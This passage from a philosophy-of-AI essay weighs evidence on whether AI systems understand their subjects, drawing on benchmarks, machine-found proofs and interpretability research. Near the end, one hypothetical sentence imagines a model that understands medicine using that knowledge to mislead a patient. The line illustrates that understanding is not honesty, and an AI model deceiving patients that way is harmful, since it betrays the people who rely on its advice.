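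The forecaster could meet Freeborn's standard for understanding. By that standard, a system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate model of the target that tracks the property without having memorised it. Stable "bridge principles" must also connect the model to the target, and the system must be able to use the model to work out the property. For the forecaster, the bridge principles include the routines that turn gauge readings into the network's inputs and its outputs into metres. Freeborn counts these routines as part of the system, so any understanding belongs to the whole forecasting service and not the network alone.

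Freeborn regards compression as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. An image classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them has compressed its training pictures, but the regularity it uses will fail when the cow is on a beach. Freeborn doesn't require knowledge of causes, and treats causal understanding as a further kind. That makes the standard easy to apply to machines, but it also means that Strevens could accept everything Freeborn says about the forecaster and still deny that the forecaster understands why the tides rise.

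Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment because they raise two questions. The first is whether a model has captured the structure of language, and the second is whether this gives it a model of the world that language describes. Most of the disagreements in the language-model column depend on the second question, and answering it requires evidence about particular models.

### Prediction and consistency as signs

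Queloz and Beckmann list five signs that someone has a mental model of a domain: concise explanations from principles, accurate predictions of new data, success on hard problems, good answers to "what if" questions, and mistakes that follow a pattern. They regard these signs as fallible evidence of understanding, not as understanding itself.

They call the prediction of new data the most direct evidence. But a language model's code length on next month's newspapers is a poor measure of whether it understands tides, because nearly all the bits encode other things. A better test would count only the bits needed to encode answers that depend on the target. On a question with eight plausible answers, guessing takes three bits, as it did with the suspects in the detective story. A system that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 needs only 0.15 bits, while one that is confidently wrong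 and gives it a probability of 0.01 needs 6.6. Unlike an ordinary mark, this score penalises a system for being sure of its mistakes.

A good average can still hide unreliable performance. In 2023 the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell and the complexity scientist David Krakauer took the brittleness of AI systems, by which they meant unpredictable errors and poor generalisation, as a key sign that these systems lacked understanding. Freeborn turns a similar idea into a test. Let ω be a situation and π a change that makes no difference to the property in question, such as giving a port's coordinates instead of its name. The system's predictions should then satisfy

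prediction(ω) ≈ prediction(π(ω)).

Freeborn offers this only as a necessary condition. A program that always answers "two metres" would pass, so the test is useful only alongside a test of accuracy.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) ran a test of this kind on current models. Kelly and colleagues built its 544 questions, which are easy for people, from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants.

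The drop of about ten points could have two different explanations. A system with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get five in a row right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵), and its errors would be scattered over all the questions, like a competent person's careless mistakes. Alternatively, a system could be perfectly reliable on most questions and fail on nearly every variant of the rest. Queloz and Beckmann's sign of patterned error is relevant here, because a cluster of failures can show which parts of a subject the system's model doesn't cover.

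Kelly and colleagues found such a cluster. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. A model that miscounts the objects in a picture may still understand counting, just as a person with poor eyesight may. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than Mitchell and Krakauer drew in 2023. The best models are still more brittle than their single-try scores suggest, but much of that brittleness comes from errors in visual perception, which are weak evidence about how well the models understand subjects they can read about.

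Consistency is also easy to overrate as evidence of understanding. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares people's answers to survey questions with those of language models. When the researchers reworded questions about values, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time, a model called Scout about 90%, and eight other models 100%. On a personality test, Scout repeated its answers to identical items about 93% of the time but contradicted itself on opposing items about 21% of the time, and both rates were higher than people's. These questions are about opinions, so they can't test knowledge, but the results show that a system can repeat itself reliably without connecting one answer to another. Most philosophers describe understanding as a grasp of connections, so checking whether answers to related questions fit together is a better test of it.

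### Hard problems and new ones

Success on new problems is stronger evidence of understanding because stored answers don't help. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* distinguishes "crystallized" understanding, which a model acquires in training and keeps in a fixed form, from "fluid" understanding, the ability to find an unfamiliar rule while working on a problem. It describes language models as weak at fluid understanding, citing in part their struggles with the ARC tests, which require a system to discover a new rule for each puzzle.

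That evidence is now out of date. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The 30-point gap also illustrates why Chen and colleagues want people to name the system, because crediting the higher score to the model alone leaves out the setup that helped it.

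Mathematics provides harder cases. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and describes it as innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Mathematicians often improve on one another's results, so this doesn't count against the model's understanding.

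On October 6, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient way to do it would also give efficient solutions to a huge range of other hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

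The system can't have looked up a construction that nobody had written down, and there are far too many possible proofs for it to have found one by blind search. It must have had some way of telling promising ideas from hopeless ones, and whatever did this is a good candidate for a model of the subject. The proof is close to decisive evidence of understanding if understanding is an ability. If understanding depends on internal organisation, the proof is strong evidence that the system had captured a lot of mathematical structure, but not that it had organised this structure into a few principles. Strevens would also want to know whether the system could tell why the construction works, which even the author of a correct proof may not know.

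### Correct answers without understanding in people

The proof also shows that correctness and understanding are separate, since mathematicians had a correct proof before they had much understanding of it. Lean can confirm that every step follows from earlier ones, but few people would say that Lean understands the conjecture. Some weeks after the release, Aaronson wrote that Moshkovitz probably understood the proof as well as anyone. By then she had studied it closely with Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer, Subhash Khot (who proposed the conjecture) and other colleagues, and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

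The same gap has become a practical problem for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. An author can now submit a correct theorem with no better grasp of it than the student had of the memorised soundness proof. The committee therefore requires a video in which an author explains the work.

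The committee is relying on the first of Queloz and Beckmann's signs, the ability to explain. This sign works fairly well for people because someone who doesn't follow a difficult proof will struggle to explain it clearly. But an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI model had written, so questions from an expert would be a better test than a video. The expert could, for instance, change an assumption in the proof and ask which steps would fail. Such questions would also be a better test of a language model than the fluency of its explanations.

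### Evidence from internal mechanisms

Researchers can examine a language model's internal workings far more easily than a person's. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, also by Beckmann and Queloz, uses such research to distinguish three levels of understanding. At the conceptual level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. At the next level, it represents facts about the world and tracks changes, as Othello-GPT does to some extent with the board. At the highest level, it has found a principle that connects many facts.

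Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, provides an example of the conceptual level. Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of activity in it that became strong when a picture, or a text in any language, concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, and that reached its highest levels only then. To test whether the model used this pattern, they fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model answered that it was the bridge. This is good evidence of a representation that unites many descriptions of the bridge, although understanding bridges requires much more than recognising one.

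The best evidence for the highest level comes from a much smaller network. Nanda and colleagues trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 55 + 71 = 126 gives 13. It soon answered all the training examples correctly but did badly on new ones. Much later in training, its accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as a rotation. Turning 55/113 of a full circle and then 71/113 leads to the same place as turning 13/113, so combining the rotations gives the remainder. The network did this on several circles, with the numbers spaced differently on each, because nearby answers are hard to tell apart on a single circle.

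The case favours the compression view in one respect, because the shorter description and the ability to handle new cases arrived together. The network made this change only when training included a penalty for large weights, which pushes a network towards simpler solutions, and other researchers found that networks become less complex as they make the transition. But Nanda and colleagues switched off parts of the network at different stages and found that the rotation method had formed before accuracy on new examples rose sharply, while stored answers were still interfering with it. For a time, the network had a mechanism for the general rule that neither its test scores nor its overall compactness would have revealed.

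Large language models seem to keep both kinds of mechanism. To add 36 and 59, a version of Claude 3.5 used one process that estimated the sum at roughly 92, another that gave its last digit as 5, and a third that gave its last two digits as 95. Together these produced the answer 95. The model built its answer out of parts, which was Levesque's test for whether someone is adding, though it didn't use the method schools teach.

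Researchers have found a less reassuring mixture in language models, in which one mechanism correctly follows the logical form of an argument but others that respond to its content can override it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument if the premises are absurd, a mistake people also make. Merullo and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by removing the weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model largely lost its ability to recite passages word for word and to answer factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically.

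Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and conclude that even broad success can't show whether a model relies on unifying principles or on many shallow rules. They are right that a test score doesn't identify the mechanism, but a system would need more shallow rules to solve more varied and unfamiliar problems, so success on such problems makes it less likely that the system relies on shallow rules. The right mechanism isn't enough either. As Chen and colleagues point out, we would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if their brain encoded it but they kept misapplying it. The most convincing case for understanding combines a mechanism that represents the right structure with evidence that the system uses it on new problems.

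If a model uses different mechanisms for different tasks, whether it understands has no single answer for the whole model. It may understand addition through one mechanism, recite a fact about the tides through another, and use a third to correctly answer a question about what would happen if the Moon were farther away.

### What an attribution of understanding leaves open

A system could meet Freeborn's conditions, or Queloz and Beckmann's, without being conscious, since neither account mentions experience. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. The comparison seems to deepen their understanding, and some philosophers think that a being without conscious imagination would miss this. Another interpretation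 is that the picture only makes the same fact easier to use. The case for requiring experience is stronger for targets such as grief or love, which a person may need to have felt in order to understand. Chen and colleagues suggest that even in these cases, experience might only be how people acquire the right mental model, not part of the understanding itself.

Saying that a language model understands tides does not imply that it is conscious, so showing that it isn't conscious would not refute the claim. None of the signs of understanding can show whether it has experiences that matter morally.

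Trustworthiness is also separate from understanding, although Queloz and Beckmann think people developed the concept of understanding largely to decide whom to trust. Signs of understanding that are reliable in people may not be reliable in machines. A law graduate who passes the bar exam has usually also acquired the general abilities that the exam is meant to test. GPT-4 could score in the top 10%, but Chen and colleagues warn that its score might not reflect the same ability to generalise. A model with a sound grasp of a legal principle may also fail to apply it if less demanding mechanisms determine its answer instead.

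Understanding doesn't guarantee honesty or good aims. A fraudster may understand finance better than most of the people he cheats, and a model that understood medicine could use that understanding to mislead a patient. People can also rely on a predictor that understands nothing. Sailors can rely on printed tide tables because they know how the tables were made, which ports and dates they cover, and how often they have been wrong.
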